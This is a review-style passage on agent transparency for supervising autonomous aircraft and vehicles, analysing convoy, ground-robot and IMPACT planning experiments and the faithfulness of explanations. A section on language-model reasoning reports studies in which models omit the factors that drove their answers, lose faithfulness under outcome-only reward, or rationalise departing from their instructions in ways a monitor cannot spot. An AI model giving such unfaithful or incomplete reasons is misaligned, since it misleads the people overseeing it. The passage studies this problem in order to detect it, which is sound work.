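Researchers can also ask people to rate their awareness, usually with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), but people can't rate what they failed to notice. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found one in which SAGAT showed a benefit from transparency and SART did not. They suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

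### Workload and where the eyes go

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration after a run. Researchers generally average the ratings, but a single score for a ten-minute run can hide five seconds in which the pilot was overwhelmed. People also interpret the scales differently. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, workload rose with transparency mainly on the physical scale, and the experimenters attributed the rise to the extra text participants had to read.

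Vogl and colleagues also used a light and a tone to prompt their aviators every 30 seconds to rate their workload from 1 to 10. This catches changes sooner, but it interrupts the pilot twice a minute. Bodily signals can be recorded without asking the pilot anything, but they can change for reasons other than workload. Pupils, for example, widen in dim light as well as with mental effort, so the researchers took resting measurements with both displays to allow for the difference in brightness.

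Eye trackers record where people look and for how long, but the reasons are hard to infer. Van de Merwe and colleagues found one experiment in which people looked longer at more transparent displays and another in which they did not. A long look may mean that the display is hard to read or worth reading. Vogl and colleagues instead treated time spent watching an automated task as a sign of distrust, but a pilot who stops watching may trust the agent or may just be busy with something else.

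Since every measure has a weakness, researchers often combine several, but the combined results can be misinterpreted. Vogl and colleagues reduced ten measures of workload and ten of awareness to statistical composites, and concluded that transparent displays made multitasking less efficient and weakened the aviators' projection of what would come next. Their own averages show the opposite on both. They had put a minus sign in front of the efficiency scores so that higher numbers would always mean more workload. Without the minus sign, efficiency averaged 0.76 and 0.83 in the two conditions with transparent displays, and 0.62 and 0.64 in the two without. Projection scores averaged 0.72 and 0.54 with transparent displays, and 0.21 and 0.36 without. (Comprehension was better without them, as the researchers say.) Scores on the workload questionnaire barely differed, with all four averages between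 59 and 63 out of 100. A designer who read only the conclusions, or only the questionnaire results, would misunderstand the displays' effects.

### Why higher trust is not better calibration

Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, though some have tried a trust score in an F-16 simulator. Vogl and colleagues used the Trust of Automated Systems Test, in which people rate nine statements on a seven-point scale. The statements cover how well they think the system performs and how well they understand it. People differ in how much they trust machines to begin with, so the researchers measured that beforehand and adjusted for it.

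The adjustment can't turn a rating into a measure of calibration, because no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to an agent that is right 75 per cent of the time. If a new display raises the average trust rating from 4 to 5, people's trust may match the agent's reliability better or worse than before. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, students rated their trust higher with the fuller display, but their rate of correct rejection did not change.

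To use trust ratings as evidence of calibration, an experimenter has to vary the agent's reliability. Suppose people using a plain display rate a reliable agent 5.0 and an unreliable one 4.5, while people using a fuller display rate them 5.5 and 3.5. Average trust is lower with the fuller display (4.5 rather than 4.75), but the gap between the agents, which is the evidence of calibration, is larger (2.0 rather than 0.5). Chen and colleagues' prediction that trust should be high for a reliable agent and low for an unreliable one is about this gap. The gap shows only that people know which agent is better. To learn whether they know when to doubt the better agent, the experimenter would have to collect a rating with each of its proposals and compare the ratings for right and wrong proposals.

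### Separating a level from the amount of information

All 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review increased transparency cumulatively, as the Army's ground-robot and planning experiments did with the SAT levels. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a more recent experiment, still compares Level 1 with all three levels together. Each increase therefore changes both the kind and the amount of information on the screen. If people do better, the forecast may have helped them, or the fuller screen may have made them look longer before answering. If they do worse, the forecast may have been useless, or the screen may have shown too much.

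An invented set of results shows what the cumulative design can miss. Each display reports the same 100 proposals, 25 of them wrong.

| Display | What it adds to the proposed action | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Nothing | 15 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | Reasons | 18 |
| Levels 1 and 3 | Expected outcomes | 18 |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Reasons and expected outcomes | 18 |
| Level 1 with filler | Equally long facts with no bearing on the choice | 15 |

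The display with Levels 1 and 3 shows that forecasts help as much as reasons do when the reasons are absent, so a designer could choose whichever is quicker to read. A cumulative experiment would miss this because it would include only the displays with Level 1, Levels 1 and 2, and all three levels. From those displays, it would seem that reasons help and forecasts add nothing.

The filler display tests whether the amount of information on the screen affects the results. For the radar detour, the filler might be another wingman's fuel state and the weather at base. If pilots had also caught 18 errors with the filler, the likely explanation would be that a busier screen slows people down and makes them more careful. The reasons and the forecasts should also take about equally long to read, so that a comparison between them measures the effect of the kind of information and not the amount.

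Some studies have partly separated the effects of the type and amount of information. In the second experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 56 psychology students received advice on avoiding collisions at sea, and the more transparent version added only the agent's confidence in each recommendation. This design tests one kind of information, but it can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of having an extra item to read. van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues gave 34 ship's navigators four levels of transparency that varied both the amount and the type of information. The thesis that includes this work, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on awareness and performance but none on workload. Attributing those effects to type or to amount would require two displays that differ in only one of them.

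A full test is hard to run because it has many conditions and pilots are harder to recruit than students. Testing each of the four combinations of levels with and without uncertainty information would take eight conditions, before any filler is added. A designer with few pilots could compare showing only Levels 1 and 3 with showing all three, and look first at F and the time taken. This would directly test whether a pilot in a hurry can do without the reasons given at Level 2.

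## Adding the agent's reasons: the convoy and ground-robot experiments

A pilot who knows why a wingman wants to leave its search leg should find it easier to refuse a bad proposal. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two Army experiments that tested this idea. People led a convoy through a simulated city while an agent called RoboLeader recommended detours.

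### A reason, and the age of the report behind it

Sixty people completed each experiment. Wright and colleagues recruited them through the University of Central Florida, and their average age was 21. After about an hour and a half of training, each person led three half-hour missions with a convoy of three vehicles: their own, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. RoboLeader recommended a detour six times per mission, and 6 of its 18 recommendations were wrong.

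To catch the wrong ones, participants had to compare the map, where icons marked possible hazards, with text messages from command, which confirmed some hazards and reported that others had cleared. The map and messages together gave them enough information to choose correctly without RoboLeader. But they were also searching camera feeds for hostile people and answering questions from command, and a new message arrived about every 30 seconds.

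Each participant saw one of three versions of RoboLeader's message. The shortest only recommended the change of route. Another added the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The fullest also gave the age of the report behind that reason, such as one hour or four. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the convoy's current route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the proposed detour.

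| Hazards on the map | RoboLeader's message | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | Decision time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route | Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 7.6 s | 1.4 | −0.79 |
| Current route | With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 7.5 s | 2.2 | −0.23 |
| Current route | With reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 8.1 s | 1.7 | −0.69 |
| Both routes | Recommendation only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 10.9 s | 1.5 | +0.24 |
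| Both routes | With reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 12.5 s | 1.5 | +0.28 |
| Both routes | With reasons and ages | 1.50 | 3.10 | 12.5 s | 1.3 | +0.01 |

The values of sensitivity (d′) and acceptance bias (c) follow from the group averages, so they are only approximate.

When the map showed one route, people who saw no reason for the agent's recommendations accepted more than half of the wrong ones, while those who saw the reason accepted about a fifth. They rejected only slightly more of the right recommendations, so the reason reduced misuse without adding much disuse. It also added no time. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong recommendations, six had seen no reasons.

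Showing the age of the report undid most of this benefit. People who saw it accepted an average of 2.65 of the six wrong recommendations, significantly more than those who saw the reason alone. Wright and colleagues had added the age to encourage people to question the information. They think it had the opposite effect because it was ambiguous. Nobody had told participants how to use it, and a four-hour-old report of a bomb could mean that the bomb was still there or that someone had dealt with it. The researchers suggest that people deferred to RoboLeader when they could not tell which was true.

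Wright and colleagues also suggest that participants had too much information to handle, but the evidence for this is weaker. The age added only a few characters to the message, and people who saw it rated their workload no higher than the others did and reported less time pressure. Ambiguity is the more plausible explanation, though confirming it would require an experiment that told some participants what the age meant.

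The trust ratings would have misled a designer who relied on them, because the group that trusted RoboLeader least was the best at catching its mistakes. That group, which saw the reason alone, rated its trust at 54 on a scale from 12 to 84. The group that saw no reason gave a rating of 59, and the group that saw both the reason and the age gave 62. Only the difference between 54 and 62 was statistically significant.

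Situation awareness did not follow decision quality either. People who saw the age of the report scored highest on questions about their surroundings, and they also tended to be better at projecting what would happen next. The researchers suspect that these people were watching their surroundings and giving less attention to the route decisions. Comprehension scores, which Level 2 information should be most likely to improve, did not differ significantly between the displays.

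### When the map already shows both routes

In the second experiment, people accepted about one wrong recommendation in six whether or not they saw reasons. Adding the ages raised the average to 1.50, but this difference was not significant.

Wright and colleagues explain the contrast by how much participants could find out for themselves. When the map marked hazards on only one route, participants depended on RoboLeader, and its reason gave them something to check against command's messages. They could compare the hazards directly when both routes were marked. As evidence, the researchers cite the participants who never saw a reason, who accepted 3.25 wrong recommendations with one route marked and 1.00 with both marked.

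That comparison leaves out how often people rejected right recommendations. With the same display, they rejected 3.75 of the 12 right recommendations when they had the richer map, and fewer than one when they had the poorer map. Sensitivity hardly changed, at 1.4 with one route marked and 1.5 with both, while acceptance bias moved from clearly negative to positive. The richer map therefore made people more willing to reject advice, but hardly better at telling good advice from bad. They made an average of 13.2 good decisions out of 18 with the richer map, compared with 14.1 with the poorer map. The best result in either experiment, 15.7, came from the poorer map with a plain reason.

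There are other reasons to be cautious about the lack of an effect. People who were already catching five errors in six had little room to improve. Each display had only 20 users, enough to detect a medium-to-large effect but perhaps not a small one. The reasons RoboLeader gave also changed between the experiments. When the map marked both routes, RoboLeader listed every hazard and how heavily it had weighed each one, for example a bomb as high, a sniper as medium and fog as low. These messages were much longer, and people who saw them took about a second and a half more to decide. The experiments can't show whether a short reason would have worked better with the richer map.

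The longer reasons had some benefits. People who saw them had narrower pupils, which suggests less mental effort, and rated the mental demand lower, although their overall workload scores did not differ significantly. People whose questionnaire answers suggested they were not prone to complacency caught more errors than the others when the screen showed reasons, but not when it showed none. However, people who also saw the ages spotted about 40 hostile targets, compared with 48 for those who saw only the reasons.

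For a wingman's display, these results favour reasons that the pilot can't get from another screen. If the pilot's map already shows the radar, repeating "radar ahead" adds little, but the source of the detection may add a lot. The display should also explain what a detection's age implies, such as "may have moved up to 3 km since detection", because "detected 4 minutes ago" alone leaves the pilot to work out whether the information is old.

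A pilot would also have less time to think than these participants did. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge each recommendation. The simulation then paused until they chose, so their decision times of 7 to 13 seconds don't show how long people would take while the convoy kept moving.

### A robot that travels with infantry

The Army's other set of experiments on showing an agent's reasons concerned the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that accompanies an infantry squad. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) asked 45 college students to watch an icon of the robot move along a route and answer questions about it. The students made no decisions, so the experiment could test what they knew but not whether they would catch a mistake.

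The simplest of the three displays showed the state of the robot's battery, mechanical parts, communications and perception in green, yellow or red. The next added coloured zones on the map for shelling, jamming and terrain. These zones served as reasons because they showed what in the environment was helping or hindering the robot. The fullest display added a forecast of the robot's condition at the end of the route and faded uncertain zones.

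Awareness barely differed among the three groups. Their average scores were 78, 78 and 76 per cent on the four questions that all of them could answer from their displays. A test of the four questions together found some difference among the groups, but no two displays differed significantly. The two fuller displays also did not differ from each other on a longer set of questions. Workload did not differ either.

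The zones did make a large difference to scores on one question, which asked why the robot's resources had fallen. Students with the plainest display scored 31 per cent, against 86 per cent with the zones and 79 per cent with the fullest display. Because the plainest display didn't contain the answer, Boyce and colleagues left the question out of the comparison across all three groups, and the scores show only that students could read the zones.

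When students with the fullest display were asked which parts they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 named the icon for the robot's current state and only three named the zones. None named the forecast or the uncertain zones, which the researchers had added to this display. Among the 15 students whose display had zones but no forecast, 11 named the zones. The forecast and the fading may have drawn attention away from the reasons without being useful themselves. With only 15 people per display, Boyce and colleagues thought the study was best treated as a pilot for later work.

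A 2016 experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with the same robot did find an effect on situation awareness. According to Bhaskara, awareness improved when the display included the agent's reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when it also included uncertainty. Reasons also raised trust, and uncertainty did not raise it further. As in the convoy experiment with the poorer map, people did worse when the researchers added a fact about the quality of the agent's information. In both experiments, viewers had to decide for themselves how much that fact, the report's age or the robot's uncertainty, mattered. A display could help them decide, so these results don't justify hiding the agent's doubts.

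The last experiment in the series, by Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, made the robot fallible. Participants watched simulated squads cross a training course, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019). The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misunderstood what was happening and acted wrongly. It always gave a reason and an expected outcome, and in some trials it also displayed its underlying logic.

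After seeing the robot make an error, participants trusted it less and rated it as less reliable, regardless of how much of its logic they had seen. The reliability ratings recovered slowly if the robot made no more errors, but these participants remained less sure of their own judgement of it than those who had never seen an error. Deeper explanations increased trust only in how the robot gathered and filtered information.

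Chen and colleagues would expect a good display to lower trust after an error, but general ratings of trust can't show whether people came to doubt the right function of the robot. Every participant saw some reasons, so the experiment compared a short explanation with a longer one and had no condition without an explanation.

### Reading a reason out of a learned policy

In all these experiments, participants could assume that the displayed reason was the real one. RoboLeader's messages followed prepared texts, and the researchers decided in advance which recommendations would be wrong. The SAT model is based on a similar assumption, that the agent has stored beliefs, goals and plans that a display can show directly. If a route planner has a rule to stay 20 kilometres from a radar, the display can show the same rule that shaped the route.

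A learned flight policy has no such record. It is usually a neural network that converts sensor readings into manoeuvres, and training adjusts its internal numbers until the manoeuvres earn high scores in simulation. None of those numbers is labelled with a reason such as "avoid the radar", so a separate module has to produce the reason, and it can get it wrong. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the decision.

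One approach compares the chosen action with its alternatives. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) presents a grid of the rewards a simulated jet would earn from its chosen action and from the alternatives, each averaged over 1,000 test runs. The grid shows, for instance, that slowing down tends to earn less. This helps an engineer see what the policy has learned to favour. It is less useful to a pilot who wants to know why the wingman has just turned south, because an average over 1,000 runs does not show what was different about this one.

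A more specific method, reward decomposition, splits the expected reward into parts. Suppose an agent scores the detour around the radar at +6 for safety, −1 for delay and −2 for ground left unsearched, a total of +3. It scores flying straight on at −5 for safety and 0 for the rest. The agent takes the detour because its total is higher, and the parts show that safety made the difference. If the agent chooses by adding these numbers, the explanation is faithful. The pilot still may not learn from it that a radar caused the low safety score, and if the receiver is faulty, the score will be wrong.

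*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, 2026) lists reward decomposition among planned additions to a learned air-traffic agent, along with explanations of what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

*xSRL* (2024) also measures how well explanations match a policy's behaviour, using agents that learn to navigate safely in a simple simulated task. Among the agents with an added safety mechanism, even the closest match between the explained risk and the agent's own had a normalised error of 33 per cent. Accuracy depended heavily on which safety mechanism the agent used, so a designer can't assume that an explanation module that works on one agent will work on another.

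An explanation can match the wingman's behaviour well and still mislead the pilot. Suppose that in training, radars usually stood on hilltops, and the policy learned to turn away from hills. A module that explained every such turn with "radar ahead" would predict the wingman's behaviour well as long as radars and hills appeared together, but the explanation would fail when the wingman flew straight at a radar on flat ground.

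### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any action, and researchers have begun to try them as cockpit assistants. *LeRAAT* (2025) connects a language model to the X-Plane flight simulator to advise pilots, for example on where to divert after a system failure in bad weather. It describes its findings as early steps. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit.

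Fluent wording is a poor guide to the quality of a decision. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models with a human controller. Giving the models a worked transcript made eight of them sound more like the controller but did not improve the scores from an automated judge. The transcript seemed to teach the models a controller's phrasing without improving their decisions. The paper recommends keeping current models out of the control loop and using them for jobs such as drafting routine transmissions.

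The reasoning that many models write out before they answer may not supply the record that a learned flight policy lacks. In tests on text tasks, this reasoning often omits or misstates what determined the answer. In one common test, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models mentioned the hint in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. It also cites a 2026 comparison of 12 openly available models whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended more on training than on model size.

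Some of that training makes the problem worse. The same paper reports that rewarding a model only for correct answers reduced its faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing its accuracy. Developers naturally reward flight agents for the outcome of the mission, so training could make an agent's stated reasons less reliable without making it fly any worse.

An agent's stated reasons can be unfaithful, and a supervisor would notice some kinds of unfaithfulness more easily than others. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that were supposed to stay faithful to a source document but sometimes departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning the departure. Claude Sonnet argued in 65 per cent of its traces that the source was misinformation, and then departed from it. This reasoning looked responsible, but a reader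 who had not seen the original instruction could not tell that the model had switched tasks. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81 per cent of cases. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so the percentages matter less than the two kinds of failure.

A stated reason can also be true and still omit what matters. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews work that separates faithfulness from "monitorability", because a model may appear faithful but be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors. For example, a wingman might truthfully report "Turning south to avoid the radar" without mentioning that it would have turned north if its northern sensor had been working, which the pilot would want to know.

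### Testing a reason before a pilot sees it

These figures come from text tasks and a simple navigation task, so a designer can't use them to estimate how often a flight agent's reasons would be wrong. But the convoy results allow a rough estimate of the harm. People who saw RoboLeader's reason caught 81 per cent of its errors, while those who saw none caught 46 per cent. If the reason were faithful for only 80 per cent of an agent's wrong proposals, and an unfaithful reason were no better than none, supervisors would catch about 74 per cent of the errors. They would catch 65 per cent if unfaithful reasons hid the errors completely.

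The real loss could be greater, because unfaithful reasons may be most common when the agent is wrong. If a faulty sensor makes a wingman turn south and the explanation module wrongly names a nearby radar as the cause, the pilot will check the map, see the radar and approve the turn more readily than if the module had given no reason.

Engineers can look for such cases by changing the situation and running the agent again. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies this kind of test to language models' explanations and finds both false reasons and reasoning that omits important parts of the decision. It also describes earlier work in which models answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", though no honest account of their reasoning could justify both answers.

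To test the wingman's explanation, engineers would first remove the radar from the simulation. If the wingman still turns south, the radar was probably not the reason, or not the only one. A no-fly zone on the direct route, for example, could have been enough to cause the turn on its own, so engineers would have to remove the hazards together as well as one at a time. They should also change things that are not in the explanation, such as the terrain or a sensor reading. If one of those changes makes the wingman fly straight, the explanation is incomplete.

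Designers can avoid part of the problem by having the display describe the route rather than the neural network's reasons for choosing it. Ordinary software can calculate "This route passes 24 km from the radar" from the map, whereas "The wingman turned because of the radar" is a claim about what happened inside the network. The pilot can use the distance to judge the route even if the agent chose it for a bad reason, but the distance doesn't show whether the agent may choose badly next time. Designers can also let a conventional planner choose the route and use the learned policy only to fly it. The display can then show the planner's constraints directly, and the policy, whose reasoning nobody can read, controls only manoeuvres that end before a pilot could read an explanation.

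## Adding projected outcomes and uncertainty: the multi-vehicle planning experiments

A conventional planner can show the constraints behind a route, forecast how each option will turn out, and list the assumptions it had to make. Researchers tested whether the forecasts and assumptions help people judge a plan. They used IMPACT, the prototype in which one person directs a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles by calling plays.

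### Plan A or plan B

Each participant defended a military base with two uncrewed aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. A simulated commander set a mission, such as searching a sector. The agent offered two plans, recommending plan A and keeping plan B as a backup, and the participant had to pick one.

Plan A was right in five of the eight missions. In the other three, the agent lacked information available to the participant, such as a change in what the commander wanted. According to Bhaskara, participants received four messages before each mission, containing patrol reports, vehicle updates or intelligence from the commander, and only two of the four were relevant. To recognize a bad plan, participants had to notice that one of these messages undercut the agent's recommendation.

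The task therefore covers only one kind of mistake, in which the agent plans sensibly from incomplete information. A wingman with a faulty sensor or a badly trained flight policy would fail in other ways, and the supervising pilot might not get any message that revealed the problem.

Two experiments used this task with different screens. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) reported the first in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. In *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) compared it with a second, which they designed to separate forecasts from uncertainty.

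| Information | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Map, with a line of text naming the play and the vehicle | Map, with the basic plan |
| Level 2 | Text about speed, coverage and capability, and a wheel whose wedges stood for these factors | Sentences about the vehicles' strengths, and sliding bars for the weight given to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage |
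| Level 3, forecasts | Combined with uncertainty | Expected success of each plan on the same four factors, and a sentence on, for example, which vehicle would arrive first |
| Uncertainty | See-through wedges and vehicle icons, and text such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" | A statement of what the agent did not know and what it assumed instead |

Participants in the first experiment used a display with Level 1 information, one with Levels 1 and 2, and one with all the information. The second experiment compared a display with Levels 1 and 2, one that added forecasts, and one that added both forecasts and uncertainty. In both experiments, each fuller display included everything in the simpler ones, so no participant saw forecasts without the agent's reasons.

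### More errors caught, with little lost

Each participant in Mercado and colleagues' experiment completed eight missions with each of the three displays. The average acceptance and rejection rates below come from Bhaskara's review. The other columns are approximate values calculated from them.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good choices in 8 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
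| Level 1 | 76% | 55% | 5.5 | 0.8 | −0.29 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 87% | 67% | 6.4 | 1.6 | −0.34 |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3, with uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 | 2.1 | −0.17 |

With the plainest display, people did only slightly better than if they had accepted plan A every time, which would have been the right choice five times in eight. Adding the agent's reasons significantly increased how often people accepted right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. Adding forecasts and uncertainty together significantly raised the rejection of wrong advice again, from 67 to 81 per cent, but the small rise in accepting right advice was not significant. The fullest display therefore reduced misuse without increasing disuse, though people using it still accepted about one wrong plan in five.

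Bhaskara credits the uncertainty information with encouraging people to question the agent. That may be right, but the forecasts appeared on the same screen, and either could have helped. Stowers and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the experiment left the role of uncertainty unclear, so they separated it from the forecasts in the next experiment.

Questionnaire and objective measures of workload showed no increase as the display presented more information, and response time did not increase either. Mercado and colleagues concluded that, unlike in earlier research, transparency had improved performance without adding to workload or response time.

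The researchers also asked separately about trust in the agent's analysis of information and trust in its recommendations. Trust in the analysis did not differ between the displays. The researchers had expected this, because the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Trust in the recommendations was higher with the fullest display than with the plainest, and the middle display did not differ significantly from either.

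Here, unlike in the convoy experiment with the poorer map, the display people trusted most also led them to reject the largest number of bad plans.

The experiment shows how people use accurate information about an imperfect plan. No participant had to deal with a false reason or a badly wrong forecast. This limits how far the results apply to a wingman, whose planner may calculate a precise arrival time from a wrong wind report.

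### Separating forecasts from uncertainty

In the second experiment, 53 students each used all three displays. They made more correct choices as transparency increased (F(2,104) = 10.31, p < .001). If the displays made no difference, chance would produce an F value this large less than once in a thousand experiments. Calculated from F, the display accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in scores, after allowing for some students being better than others throughout. Rated workload did not change.

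An overall test of this kind does not identify which displays differed. When Stowers and colleagues compared them in pairs, students accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice significantly more often with the fullest display than with Levels 1 and 2. But the fullest display added both forecasts and uncertainty, and the researchers report no significant gain from adding uncertainty to a display that already had forecasts. Students scored highest when the display showed uncertainty, so it may have helped a little, but the experiment does not establish that it did.

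*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports the same general pattern, with better performance and calibration in the more transparent conditions and no significant rise in perceived workload. The article describes the first display as showing basic information, the second as showing reasons, and the third as showing reasons with uncertainties, so it does not separately estimate the effect of adding forecasts.

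Other experiments provide more evidence about forecasts, though the results are mixed. In the 2017 version of the ground-robot experiment that *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reviews, participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot. Adding forecasts to the reasons made them better at predicting the robot's future state, as expected, since the forecast was on the screen. It also made them better at explaining the robot's current action. A person who sees a forecast that the robot will run short of battery may more easily understand why it chose the shorter route.

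A 2015 route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara also reviews, had less encouraging results. Participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot, and had to get them to the destination with enough fuel and battery. They used less fuel when the display included reasons. Adding a bar graph that forecast how each choice would affect the total seems to have made their fuel decisions worse, even though the forecast concerned what they were supposed to conserve. They used significantly more fuel than with reasons alone, though still less than with the plainest display. Battery use did not show the same differences.

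It is therefore too early to say that forecasts improve decisions in general. They improved awareness of the ground robot but worsened fuel use in the route-planning task. In the base-defence task, either the benefit was too small to confirm on its own, or something else was added along with the forecasts that could have produced it.

### Whether the extra information takes extra time

Bhaskara concluded in 2017 that transparency did not appear to affect response time, but Stowers and colleagues found that students took significantly longer, by a few seconds, with the fullest display than with Levels 1 and 2. The 2020 article treats the delay as a small drawback given the better decisions.

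The two conclusions rest on different experiments. Bhaskara drew on Mercado and colleagues' result, the convoy experiments and the route-planning work with soldiers, but had no response times from the second IMPACT experiment. Even in that set, people in one route-planning experiment spent longer at each checkpoint when the display gave reasons. Mercado and colleagues found no significant difference, but there may still have been one, because variation between missions can easily hide a delay of a second or two.

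The two IMPACT screens also presented information in different formats. A see-through wedge takes almost no time to notice, while two sentences about what the agent doesn't know and what it has assumed take several seconds to read. Nobody has compared the two formats directly on this task, so this is only a likely explanation. It is consistent with *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, in which van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues found that ship's navigators took longer to understand a situation when the display included the agent's reasoning.

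An earlier target-classification experiment by Helldin and colleagues found that greater transparency increased workload as well as the time taken. Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, notes that the display showing the agent's reasoning contained far more information than the others, and that participants thought more training would have made them faster and better. Practice might therefore reduce the delay for a pilot who uses the same display every week.

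Extra information can also save time when it replaces work people would otherwise do. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) asked people to assign the best uncrewed vehicle to each mission, with money at stake. Participants could check the agent's advice with a calculator, but each check incurred a penalty. They took longer over high-risk decisions when the display was plain. A more transparent display removed that delay, and people checked the advice less often.

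However, their decisions were no more accurate. They saved time partly by doing fewer checks, which is helpful if the display had already shown them what the checks would have revealed, but dangerous if it had only made the advice look better supported. The first seems more likely here, since accuracy did not fall either.

These results are consistent with a fuller display adding reading time but removing some checking time. In the second IMPACT experiment, the added reading seems to have taken longer than the checking it saved. The opposite happened for risky decisions in Loft and colleagues' task. In the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, responses were faster in some, slower in others and no different in the rest. Designers should assume a delay of a few seconds when a display adds sentences to a plan the pilot could otherwise judge at a glance.

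The IMPACT experiments measured that delay but not its consequences. In *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) concede that this line of research tested static decisions, each "a frozen slice of time". No mission depended on the one before, whereas an approaching aircraft would keep moving while the pilot decided.

### Better choices with a less popular display

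Students in the second IMPACT experiment made their best choices when the display showed both forecasts and uncertainty, but they rated that display the least usable. They rated the display with forecasts but no uncertainty the most usable. In the first experiment, participants rated the display with forecasts and uncertainty more usable than the plainest one and about as usable as the one with reasons.

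Trust followed a similar pattern. In the first experiment, it was highest with the fullest display. In the second, trust in the agent's recommendations peaked when the display included forecasts and declined when it added uncertainty. At face value, the results seem to conflict on whether people like an agent to report its uncertainty.

Much of the disagreement comes from which displays the experiments compared. The first experiment had no display that added forecasts without uncertainty, so the effect of its fullest display includes everything added after the reasons. Both results would make sense if forecasts raise trust and showing uncertainty lowers it slightly. The ground-robot experiment also fits this explanation, since trust rose when the display added forecasts and then fell slightly, though not significantly, when it added uncertainty. Similarly, *Effects Of Agent Transparency On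 Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) summarises two studies as showing that trust rose with transparency up to a point, and that adding uncertainty did not raise it further.

The researchers also measured trust at different times in the two experiments. In the first, they analysed trust only after the first set of missions, when each participant had used one display, so they were comparing different people's first impressions. In the second, they followed trust over the whole session and adjusted for participants' existing attitudes. People may welcome an agent's statement of its limits at first and find it tiresome by the twentieth mission, although neither experiment tested this directly.

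Trust also depends on which function of the agent people are rating. In the second experiment, trust in the agent's analysis was highest when the display included uncertainty, but trust in its recommendations was not. This is consistent with people coming to trust the agent's warnings more and its doubtful recommendations less. A single trust score would average the two ratings and hide the difference.

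Usability is harder to dismiss, because people may not read a display they dislike. Stowers and colleagues presented uncertainty in both graphics and text, but did not measure reactions to each separately. They suggest that intuitive graphics might be easier to use and quicker to process than text, and that an exact figure such as "80 % probable" might affect people very differently from a vague graphic. However, a faded icon is quick to see but doesn't show what is uncertain. In Boyce and colleagues' ground-robot experiment, none of the 15 students who saw faded zones named them as useful.

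An agent's tone can also affect trust. *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming* (2017), a small study of agent-assisted mission planning, compared an agent that criticised the operator's plan with one that complimented it. The paper reports that criticism improved people's perception of the agent and their trust in it at every level of transparency, most noticeably when transparency was low.

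People usually prefer compliments, but criticism of a plan is more informative because it points to something the operator may have missed, while a compliment confirms what the operator already thinks. When the display gives few reasons, a criticism may be the only evidence that the agent has analysed the plan, which could explain why the effect was larger with such displays. The finding concerns trust and perception, so it does not show that a critical agent would help pilots choose better plans. A pilot might also trust a confident criticism that is wrong.

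### Telling the pilot what the plan assumes

The uncertainty in the IMPACT experiments was mostly about the environment, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed or how long a search would take. A pilot who sees only the agent's overall confidence in its advice, such as "medium confidence", knows to be careful but not what to check. If the display mentions fog, the pilot can check whether the weather is clearer than the agent's information suggests.

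RoboLeader gave the age of its reports but left people to work out what might have changed since. The second IMPACT display was more specific. It stated, for instance, that the length of a search was uncertain and that the agent had assumed the missing man would be found quickly. Someone who had just read a message about a large search area could see at once which part of the plan was at risk.

For the radar detour, a statement in the same form might read, "Radar type uncertain. Route assumes the smaller type, with a reach of 20 km." The earlier version, "Radar may be a larger type with a reach of 25 km", gives the alternative but leaves the pilot to infer which type the route was designed for. If the screen showed the assumption, a pilot who knew the enemy was using larger radars could tell the planner which figure to change.

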